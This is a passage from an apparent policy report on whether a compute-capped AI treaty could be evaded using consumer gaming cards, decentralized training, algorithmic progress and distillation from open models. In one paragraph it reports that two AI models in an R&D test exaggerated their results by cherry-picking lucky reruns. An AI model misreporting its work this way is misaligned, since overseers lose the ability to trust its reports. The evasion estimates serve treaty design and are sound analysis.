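Memory prices also move in cycles. They rose steeply in 2017 and 2018, manufacturers expanded production, and prices crashed in 2019. If this shortage ends the same way, it will have delayed the trend without changing its slope. When hardware performance per dollar normally improves by 30% a year, a 50% price increase cancels about a year and a half of progress. A shortage that lasted as long as AI spending kept rising would slow the trend more, because prices might not come back down.

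### Matrix units in ordinary processors

The circuits that made AI chips fast are spreading to ordinary chips. Microsoft requires Copilot+ laptops to have an AI unit capable of 40 trillion low-precision operations per second, about a fiftieth of what an H100 does at 8 bits. Recent iPhones and Macs have similar units. Most of these units are built to run finished models and are poorly suited to training, but manufacturers can now fit this much computing power into a cheap device.

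LineShine shows how powerful ordinary processors can be. It has no graphics chips, because US export rules stopped its builders from getting American ones. Its processor, the LX2, includes instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers and does 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second at 690 watts (Cozma 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*). Both figures are close to an H100's.

LineShine compares much less favorably at the lower precision that AI uses. TOP500 (2026) reports that LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on a test that allows lower precision as on the standard 64-bit test. A Japanese machine with Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran 24 times as fast as its own 64-bit result.

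Matrix units could still raise the world's uncovered compute quickly for a while. If a new unit made the average PC eight times as fast at AI arithmetic, and owners took eight years to replace their machines, total computing power would grow by an extra 30% a year for those eight years, and then the extra growth would stop. The price-performance studies would miss most of this growth because Epoch AI's hardware data leave out general-purpose processors.

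An evader who can buy hardware would gain much less from the spread of matrix units, because Nvidia's gaming cards have had tensor cores since 2018 and remain a far better buy for training than laptops. The spread is therefore a reason to expect faster growth in total computing power, but only a weak reason to expect faster growth in computing power per dollar.

### How a treaty would change the trend

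All of these trends come from a world without a cap on training. A treaty would remove some of the demand for AI chips, which would have two opposite effects on consumer hardware. It would cut the money that pays for better chips, but it would also free factories to make cheaper ones.

Buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, according to a sum of Epoch AI's figures. Much of that money goes to Nvidia as profit, so chip factories depend on AI less than the totals suggest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, attributed roughly 15% of its 2024 revenue to AI accelerators. That share was rising fast, but phones, PCs and ordinary servers still paid for most of its factories. High-bandwidth memory brought in around a fifth of memory sales the same year.

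A treaty wouldn't eliminate all of this demand. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, which takes many chips, and a freeze at today's level would let companies continue training models as large as the current ones. But companies have been buying chips because they expect growth, and they would cancel many orders if they stopped expecting it.

Less investment would eventually mean slower progress. TSMC and its suppliers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on new factories and processes, and they would have less reason to do so without their fastest-growing customers. Some evidence suggests that consumer demand alone can sustain decent progress. Between 2006 and 2021, when gaming accounted for most graphics chip sales, the chips' price-performance grew by 33% a year. Future growth may be slower than that, because each new generation of factories costs more than the last.

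Factory capacity freed from making AI chips would have the opposite effect. The RTX 5090 and Nvidia's AI chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, and ordinary memory can be made in the same factories as high-bandwidth memory. The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had well over ten times the computing power of all the graphics cards shipped that quarter, assuming the average card is a tenth as fast as an RTX 5090. Manufacturers could not sell that much computing power to gamers at current prices. Redirecting even a small part of the capacity would make cards and memory much cheaper.

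Surplus AI chips would also lose value, which would make it easier to acquire the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities.

The freed capacity would have the earliest effect. A chip spends only a few months in production, so a manufacturer could change what it makes within a year, and falling orders would lower memory prices even sooner. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when graphics card prices fell steeply. Mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum had become less profitable over the previous year, and that September Ethereum stopped paying people to run graphics cards.

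Lower investment would take longer to affect hardware, because a factory takes two to four years to build and chip designers plan several years ahead. Projects already under way would keep delivering better hardware, so the slowdown in consumer chips would probably start three to five years after the treaty. A treaty could therefore make uncovered hardware cheaper in the first few years, when inspectors have the least experience, and slow the growth of that hardware later.

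### Three growth rates

The figures below are yearly growth rates for the 16-bit speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of uncovered hardware buys. They are judgements based on the evidence above, without formal probabilities.

| Rate | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 5.0 years | 16.5 years |
| Central | 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
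| High | 50% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

The low rate assumes that gains from lower precision have ended and that investment falls or memory stays scarce. It is slightly above the growth in memory per dollar and below the 20% growth in raw speed. The latest gaming cards improved more slowly than this, but one generation is weak evidence that growth will stay that slow for a decade.

The central rate falls between the 26% rate for top gaming cards and the 33% rate for graphics chips in general. The 33% figure deserves more weight because it is based on 470 chips over 15 years, mostly before the AI boom. It is also the best available guide to a market in which AI companies buy less.

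The high rate would require consumer hardware to improve as fast as AI chips did between 2023 and 2025. That could happen if memory became cheap again and freed factory capacity went to gaming cards, but that pace would be hard to sustain for more than a few years.

If shipments are flat and prices are stable, the same rates can be used for the total computing power of gaming cards. A projection should also start from actual card prices. If shops charge 50% more than the list price when a treaty begins, every date calculated from the list price at the central rate will be about a year and a half too early, unless prices come back down.

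Growth under a treaty might well follow more than one of these rates over time. If cost-effectiveness grew by 50% a year for three years, as freed capacity reached the consumer market, and then by 15% a year for seven years, uncovered hardware would be about nine times as cost-effective after a decade. Steady growth of 30% a year would make it about 14 times as cost-effective, but hardware would improve more under the two-phase path over the first six years.

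## Estimating how much uncovered hardware one run could use

The graphics cards shipped in one year could in theory do enough arithmetic in a year for ten frontier training runs, but nobody could use more than a tiny part of that to train one model. The cards belong to strangers who switch them off for much of the day, and many have too little memory. Home internet connections are also about a thousand times slower than the links between machines in a data centre.

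The usable fraction is the share of uncovered compute that one actor could gather and join in a single training run. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply four shares:

usable fraction = share the actor can obtain × share with enough memory × share online at once × share left after connection losses

These shares measure computing power, not the number of machines, so one fast card counts as much as several slow ones. The shares are multiplied together, so if each were 10%, the usable fraction would be only 0.01%.

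### Why training chips exchange data

A training run splits each batch of text among its chips. Each chip computes how the model's parameters should change to fit its part of the batch. The chips then average these results, called gradients, so that they all start the next batch with the same model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips exchange updates several times a second.

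Each exchange is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 million bits per second. One exchange would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 of them, so training would last about 5,000 years.

Memory is the other obstacle. Standard training methods use roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because a chip has to store gradients and running averages as well as the model. A model with 8.6 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 gigabytes, more than four times what an RTX 5090 has. Data centres get around this by splitting the model among several chips, but the chips then have to pass intermediate results back and forth as well.

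### Training with less communication

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500. The M sites then measure how far each copy θ_m has moved from the shared starting point θ, and average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

A second update rule applies Δ to the shared model as if it were an ordinary gradient, and every site continues training from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data, and the final model is only slightly worse.

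The copies drift apart while they train alone, though, and the damage grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one site to eight was as costly as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with N sites loses a factor of

1.5^(log₈ N)

For 10,000 sites, that is a factor of about 6. Eight sites are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but this is the best published guide to the loss in a very large network.

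Later methods reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working. Other methods send less precise numbers, or only the largest changes, saving the rest for a later round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) avoids waiting for slow or broken sites. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, a system split into 16 groups kept 86% of its capacity doing useful work despite constant failures, compared with 40% for a single group. Each group would have 150,000 chips, so the result applies to linking large data centres and has little bearing on home computers.

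*SPICE* (November 2026) is more relevant to large networks of small machines. Each machine sends fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

The memory problem remains, because every site in DiLoCo trains the whole model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) avoids this by dividing a model's specialised parts among machines, and trains a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The Australian startup Pluralis uses a pipeline instead. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, compresses its results about a hundredfold and passes them to the next machine. Machines that hold the same layers average 5% of their parameters at a time, in the background.

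### The record so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community runs over the internet from runs that large companies spread over several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible company run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. A treaty would cover that hardware, so only the community runs are a useful guide to uncovered compute.

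The table lists the main ones. Where the developers gave no total, the table estimates one using the common rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (word fragment).

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Sites or machines | Utilisation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 at once | 36–41% | data-centre chips |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | about 3 × 10^23 | not published | not published | probably data-centre chips |
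| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | about 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 at once on average | about 24% | data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 100 at once | 24% | gaming, workstation and some data-centre cards |

Connection losses can be small when there are few sites and each is powerful. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run on up to 112 H100s, in machines of eight GPUs each, across three continents. The machines trained independently for 38 minutes and then took about eight minutes to synchronise worldwide, or less than two when all were in the United States. Utilisation was 43% without communication, 41% within the United States and 36% worldwide.

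In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called its Consilience 40B the largest distributed training run of its kind up to then. Training a model of that size takes about 640 gigabytes of memory, which suggests the run used data-centre chips. The run also shows that a large total of FLOP doesn't guarantee a capable model. Consilience scored 24% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, which is no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% with a fifth as much computation.

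Covenant-72B was a clear improvement. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the run's sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and synchronised in 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of their time computing. Utilisation was much lower, at about 24% judging by the batch sizes in the report. The finished model roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, on standard tests. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

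Training Covenant-72B took nearly half of the FLOP that MIRI's cap would allow, but it is weak evidence about consumer hardware because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to register under MIRI's draft.

Consumer cards have a shorter record. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 project in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days what would have taken a standard machine with eight data-centre chips over three months. The best recent evidence is Pluralis-8B, which was trained over 40 days in May and June 2026 and is described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders could join if they had a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory and a fast connection. They contributed 330 machines, with about 60 taking part at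 a time, and Pluralis ran another 44 itself.

Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and training recovered even when many left at once. The system processed 63% as much text per unit of peak speed as a cluster of H100s. The model learned almost as well as a reference version trained in a data centre, but the reference used the same compression, so the comparison does not measure any harm the compression did to learning.

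The network that trained Pluralis-8B still differed considerably from a group of ordinary home computers. Of the outside machines, 55% had gaming cards and the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, which suggests that many of the cards were in servers. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages of the pipeline on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the total speed. The whole network had a peak speed equal to about 40 H100s, and at the pace of this run it would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

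### How fast these runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. The internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI gave for earlier runs. Frontier runs have meanwhile grown to about 10^27 FLOP, some 2,000 times as large as Covenant-72B. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants in the network behind Covenant-72B then spent 70 days competing to improve a much smaller model, each training separately rather than pooling their hardware in one run.

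Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at frontier scale and that the harder part is gathering enough hardware. It bases its upper limit on Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much hardware strangers will buy if a network pays them. Epoch AI bases its lower limit on Folding@home, which ran on volunteers' machines. The two cases suggest that today's largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Epoch AI concludes that internet runs probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

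Epoch AI's article gives the speed of Covenant's network as 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about a tenth of that. The lower figure also fits Epoch AI's own growth range better, so the higher one is probably a mistake.

A treaty would change this race by stopping the frontier from moving. Under a freeze at 10^27 FLOP, internet runs would have to grow 2,000-fold to reach the cap. To reach the cap in MIRI's draft, a run like Covenant-72B would only have to double, while one like Pluralis-8B would have to grow about 30-fold.

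### Folding@home

Folding@home is the largest case of people pooling their own computers for research. Volunteers install a program that simulates how proteins move, which helps in the search for drugs. In the spring of 2020, the coronavirus pandemic brought many new volunteers. The project peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI notes that this was more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

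Even so, Folding@home had only a small part of the world's computing capacity. Its capacity in 2020 was between 0.2% and 1.2% of AI Impacts' estimate of the world total at the end of 2015, and that total had grown by 2020. Few causes will attract as many volunteers as the pandemic did.

At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training took. But it could not have trained GPT-4, because training is much harder to divide among separate computers than protein simulation. Folding@home's server gives each computer a short stretch of simulation with its own starting position. The computer works on it for hours without needing anything from the other volunteers, then sends back a small file. If it never replies, the server gives the job to someone else. In training, each step starts from a model that combines all the computers' earlier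 work. DiLoCo lets sites exchange updates less often, but every site still has to send and receive updates as large as the model throughout the run. Each protein simulation also fits on an ordinary graphics card, whereas a large language model doesn't.

One part of modern AI training, reinforcement learning, does resemble Folding@home. An already trained model attempts many problems and learns from its successes, and separate machines can make those attempts independently. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way with contributors around the world. According to Epoch AI, the machines that made the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Slow connections therefore hinder reinforcement learning less than they hinder training a new model, though each machine still needs enough memory to run the model.

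### A worked example

Suppose a project asks owners of gaming cards to join a year-long run. The estimate starts with one year's shipments of these cards, which could do 10^28 FLOP during the run at 30% utilisation. The shares below are assumptions, and there is little evidence for some of them.

| Factor | Assumed share |
|---|---|
| Share the project can obtain | 1% |
| Share with enough memory | 25% |
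| Share online at once | 25% |
| Share left after connection losses | 20% |
| Usable fraction | 0.0125%, or 1 part in 8,000 |

One percent of a year's shipments is 480,000 cards. If a quarter of them were online at once, the project would have about 0.25% of the total, near the low end of Folding@home's share.

The memory share is based on the assumption that 3% of cards have the 24 gigabytes of memory that Pluralis required. These cards are the fastest on the market, about eight times as fast as the average one, so they hold about a quarter of the computing power.

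The online share comes from Covenant-72B, where on average 17 of at least 70 participants contributed at any one time. That run allowed only 20 at once, so it is an imperfect guide to how often people leave their computers on.

The connection losses have two parts. The first is lower utilisation, which was about 20% in the stages of Pluralis-8B that outsiders joined, two thirds of the 30% assumed for gaming cards in one place. The second is the loss of quality when copies of the model drift apart. The project would have about 3,600 suitable cards online at once. If seven cards held each copy, there would be about 500 copies, for which the formula above gives a 3.4-fold loss. Together, the two losses would leave about 20% of what the same cards could contribute in one place (two thirds divided by 3.4).

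Multiplying 10^28 by the usable fraction gives about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 800 times less than a frontier run. The resulting model would be as good as one trained in a data centre with slightly more compute than MIRI's cap allows. The cards would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, because some of their work is wasted when copies of the model drift apart. Under a treaty that counts operations, the run would therefore be at about four times the cap.

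If every share were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be 16 times higher or lower, between about 8 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier run would still be 50 times larger than the highest figure. The 1% share is probably the most generous assumption. It implies 14,400 suitable cards over the year, but only 612 distinct internet addresses asked to join Pluralis-8B. With 612 cards, the example would come to less than 10^23 FLOP.

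If an actor buys the hardware instead of relying on volunteers, the last three shares are close to 100%, because a buyer can choose cards with enough memory, run them day and night, and connect them in one building. The 500 RTX 5090s that could reach MIRI's cap in a year make up about 0.01% of the computing power in a year's shipments, which is nearly the same as the usable fraction in the example. Repeating a frontier run in the same time would take about 10% of the computing power in those shipments.

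## Adjusting for better training methods

Five hundred RTX 5090s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, but the resulting model would be much less capable than frontier models. A few years from now, the same cards would produce a much better model in the same time, because developers keep improving training methods and data to get more capability from each operation. This is called algorithmic progress, and by most estimates it is faster than the improvement in hardware.

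If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of a every year, then after t years

FLOP needed = FLOP needed today / a^t

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and a is 3. The requirement falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.2 × 10^24 after four, and it drops below 10^24 after about 4.2 years. For a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, the requirement would take 6.3 years to fall to 10^24. For the first model, it would take 6.6 years if a were 2 and less than three years if a were 5.

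Effective compute accounts for better training methods by multiplying the FLOP of a run by a^t, where a is the yearly gain in training efficiency and t is the number of years since a chosen base year. With a threefold yearly gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would have as much effective compute as a run of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP today.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger budgets and better methods. An evader with a fixed budget would still benefit from better hardware and methods, but not from larger budgets.

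### How researchers measure it

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how much better newer models perform than older ones of similar size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered usable data on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard texts. They started from a known scaling law:

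L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

In this formula, a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and training data. The best-fitting values of n and d give the speed of progress. Since a run's FLOP is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at a rate of n + d.

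The computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. Over four years, it would fall 10-fold at the slow end of that range and 1,600-fold at the fast end.

Ho and colleagues are cautious about extrapolating. Their central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not see a gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

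### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without each of several well-known improvements, and measured how much more computation the version without it needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

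Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, the usual language model before 2017, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a transformer looks at many tokens at once. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the computing needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of leading 2017 models, and that early transformers would cut it by a factor of 352 at 2023's scale. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more in large runs, contributed another factor of 3.7.

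The paper's estimated total gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Gains that depend on scale account for 88% of the logarithm of that total. The large-scale figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and are sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned.

Small developers gain less from new methods than large ones, but this does little to help a cap because the uncovered runs that matter for a treaty are still large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress in methods may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over the same time. But the 2023 scale in the study is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which seven RTX 5090s could reach in a year. A run at MIRI's cap would be about 75 times larger and would get the full benefit of the transformer.

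The finding matters more for methods that nobody has invented yet. If the next big improvement helps only above 10^26 FLOP, it would do little for an evader at 10^24 FLOP. Past rates may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the requirement will fall. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger modern transformers, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against a plain transformer.

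### Newer estimates

More recent work has widened the range of estimates. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate, also by Ho and others, of about sixfold a year. This estimate is based on various benchmarks rather than text prediction, so it can include gains from post-training that the 2024 figure leaves out. Barnett puts the yearly factor between 3 and 60.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by contrast, finds that among models released between 2022 and 2025, improvements shared by the whole industry cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of 7.5, or about twofold a year. Developers differed much more, with some needing up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. An evader would have to rely mostly on published methods, so it could start well behind the best companies.

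Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining old and new model designs with old and new datasets. Taken at face value, their result means that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering text better. An evader can download a filtered dataset and use it without the skill needed to make it.

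Some estimates that appear to agree measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post critical of the usual figures, compares three estimates of about three- or fourfold progress a year. Two of them concern training. The third concerns the cost of running a model of given ability. The post accepts that this cost has fallen threefold a year, but mostly because developers train small models on the outputs of ever better large ones. That source of progress would end if the large models stopped improving.

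| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1 |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 2 |
| Ho and others, 2025, cited in *From AGI to ASI* | Benchmark scores of modern models | about 6 |
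| Barnett | Range of published estimates | 3–60 |

### Why progress might slow under a cap

All of these rates come from years in which training runs grew severalfold annually. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a cap would prevent developers from using them and make them harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test but prove to be a major advance in a large one.

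*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ability C depends on training compute T and the quality of methods A as follows:

C = T × min(A, T)

Better methods help only until A reaches T. If a cap fixed T, ability would stop rising at T².

But the same work raises an objection to applying this to a treaty. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected to do large runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at the permitted size, and nobody knows how many such methods exist. Better data filtering, for instance, may not need large training runs.

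The cap's level also matters. A freeze at 10^27 FLOP would let companies keep testing methods at any scale they have used so far. MIRI's draft sets a far lower cap, which would rule out most such tests, and also restricts the research itself.

### What existing AI systems could contribute

A cap on training doesn't remove existing AI systems, which are now speeding up AI research. The best evidence is from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this estimate is based on a combined benchmark score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October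 2025 as it did earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

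If the doubling is right, progress could continue at a good pace even with training compute frozen. Suppose larger runs and better methods used to contribute equally. If the total pace has doubled while compute has kept growing at the same rate, better methods must be advancing three times as fast as before. Freezing compute would then leave progress at one and a half times its original pace. With the lower figure of 1.4, progress would continue at about 90% of its original pace.

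This calculation assumes that researchers could keep running experiments as they do now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

speed of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Cotra estimates very roughly that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by ten. On its own, that would make methods advance about 3.2 times as fast. A treaty that cut computing power for experiments to a tenth would cancel that gain. Cotra also expects each further improvement to take more work than the last, so the help from AI would have to keep growing to maintain the pace.

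Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulates AI progress with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power for running AI systems. Progress feeds on itself and keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. Progress never keeps accelerating in the fifth of simulations where that rate is slowest, but does so in 85% of the fifth where it is fastest. The model leaves out limits on training runs and experiments, which a treaty would impose, so 49% is probably too high for a world with a cap on training.

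Existing AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at producing original ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the publication, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, about eight days on a cluster of 16 chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments and reporting those that scored well by chance.

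Two newer models had probably seen the publication during training, and they still failed to match it. Prime Intellect, which develops distributed training, saw a similar result when it had AI agents compete to train a small model quickly. Some did well, but none found a fundamentally new method.

Refining known methods is different because it doesn't require large experiments. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as users of an older model, Opus 4.6, made in eight. An evader with limited hardware would need to do this kind of work.

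On this evidence, training methods would keep improving for years under a treaty that left researchers free to work, with AI systems doing much of the engineering. Progress would be considerably slower if the treaty also kept most skilled people from working on these methods, because today's AI systems can't replace their judgement. That could change if the AI systems still allowed under a freeze became better at research.

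### Starting from a released model

An evader can avoid most of the cost of training from scratch by starting from the released weights (parameter values) of an open model.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Learning from a better model's worked answers is far more efficient than finding those answers independently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large model R1, to train several smaller open models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests.

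If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is a guess, one pass through them would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

Twenty RTX 5090s would have enough memory for this run and could finish it in about a week. The cluster would be well within MIRI's hardware limits, and the run would use less than a tenth of the computation at which monitoring starts. MIRI's ban on post-training begins at 10^23 FLOP, about 130 times what the run would use.

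Further training also takes less expertise than it used to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how an existing model post-trained a smaller one from fairly vague instructions. An evader short of engineers could use such a model to do some of their work, unless the company running the model noticed and refused.

These shortcuts have limits. A student rarely becomes much better overall than its teacher, so distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its teacher in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but it needs more computation as the problems get harder. Training from scratch is still the better comparison for an evader who wants to go far beyond every existing model, but it is largely the wrong one for an evader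 who wants to match a model from before the treaty, because that evader can use released weights or distillation.

### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single top gaming card matched the benchmark scores of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in practical use is probably somewhat longer, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on benchmarks. The measurement is over a year old, but the RTX 5090 is still the top gaming card, so any change since then has come from better models.

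Consumer hardware can run models that lag the frontier by only a short time, but training those models takes far more computing power. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 in compressed form, on 36 trillion tokens. That implies about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 more than 3,000 years. This amount of computation is also seven times MIRI's cap, so a treaty with a limit that low would stop companies from training the small models that now keep consumer hardware close to the frontier.

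A freeze at 10^27 would have no such effect. Companies could keep training small models and distilling large ones into them, and the models that run on gaming cards would move closer to the slowed frontier. Nobody knows how close they could get, because that depends on how much ability fits into 32 gigabytes of memory.

### Who benefits first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods. More people can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developer, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

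In one example, three developers with different budgets all want a certain ability. As methods improve, the one with the most computing power reaches it first. By the time the second developer catches up, the leader has moved on to something better. Better methods therefore spread dangerous abilities, but a large company usually discovers them before a small group does, which gives the company and its government some time to prepare defences.

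This order depends on the leaders having more computation than anyone else. A freeze at 10^27 FLOP preserves much of their advantage at first. Companies that obey it could still train with a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP available to someone with 500 gaming cards. If training efficiency triples every year, that lead equals 6.3 years of progress in training methods. But the companies' runs would stop growing while the evader's hardware kept improving, so the lead would shrink every year.

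Under MIRI's draft, the leaders would have no such advantage in new training. A company with billions of dollars could legally use no more computation in one run than a group that spent $1 million on gaming cards. The access effect would continue, and the performance effect would mainly benefit people who broke the rules. Companies would still have the strong models they trained before the treaty, which would help them defend against abilities those models already have. But the first warning of an ability beyond those models might come from someone evading the treaty.

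### Three rates of progress

Each rate below is the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given ability might fall each year under a cap. The rates are for a training run of around 10^24 FLOP that starts from scratch. Like the hardware rates, they are judgements without formal probabilities.

| Rate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Time from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
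| Low | 1.5 | 21 months | 11.4 years | 17 years |
| Central | 2.5 | 9 months | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| High | 6 | 5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The low rate applies if most future gains depend on larger runs, or if restrictions keep most skilled researchers from working on training methods. It is below all the historical estimates because those come from a period of open research and fast growth in computation.

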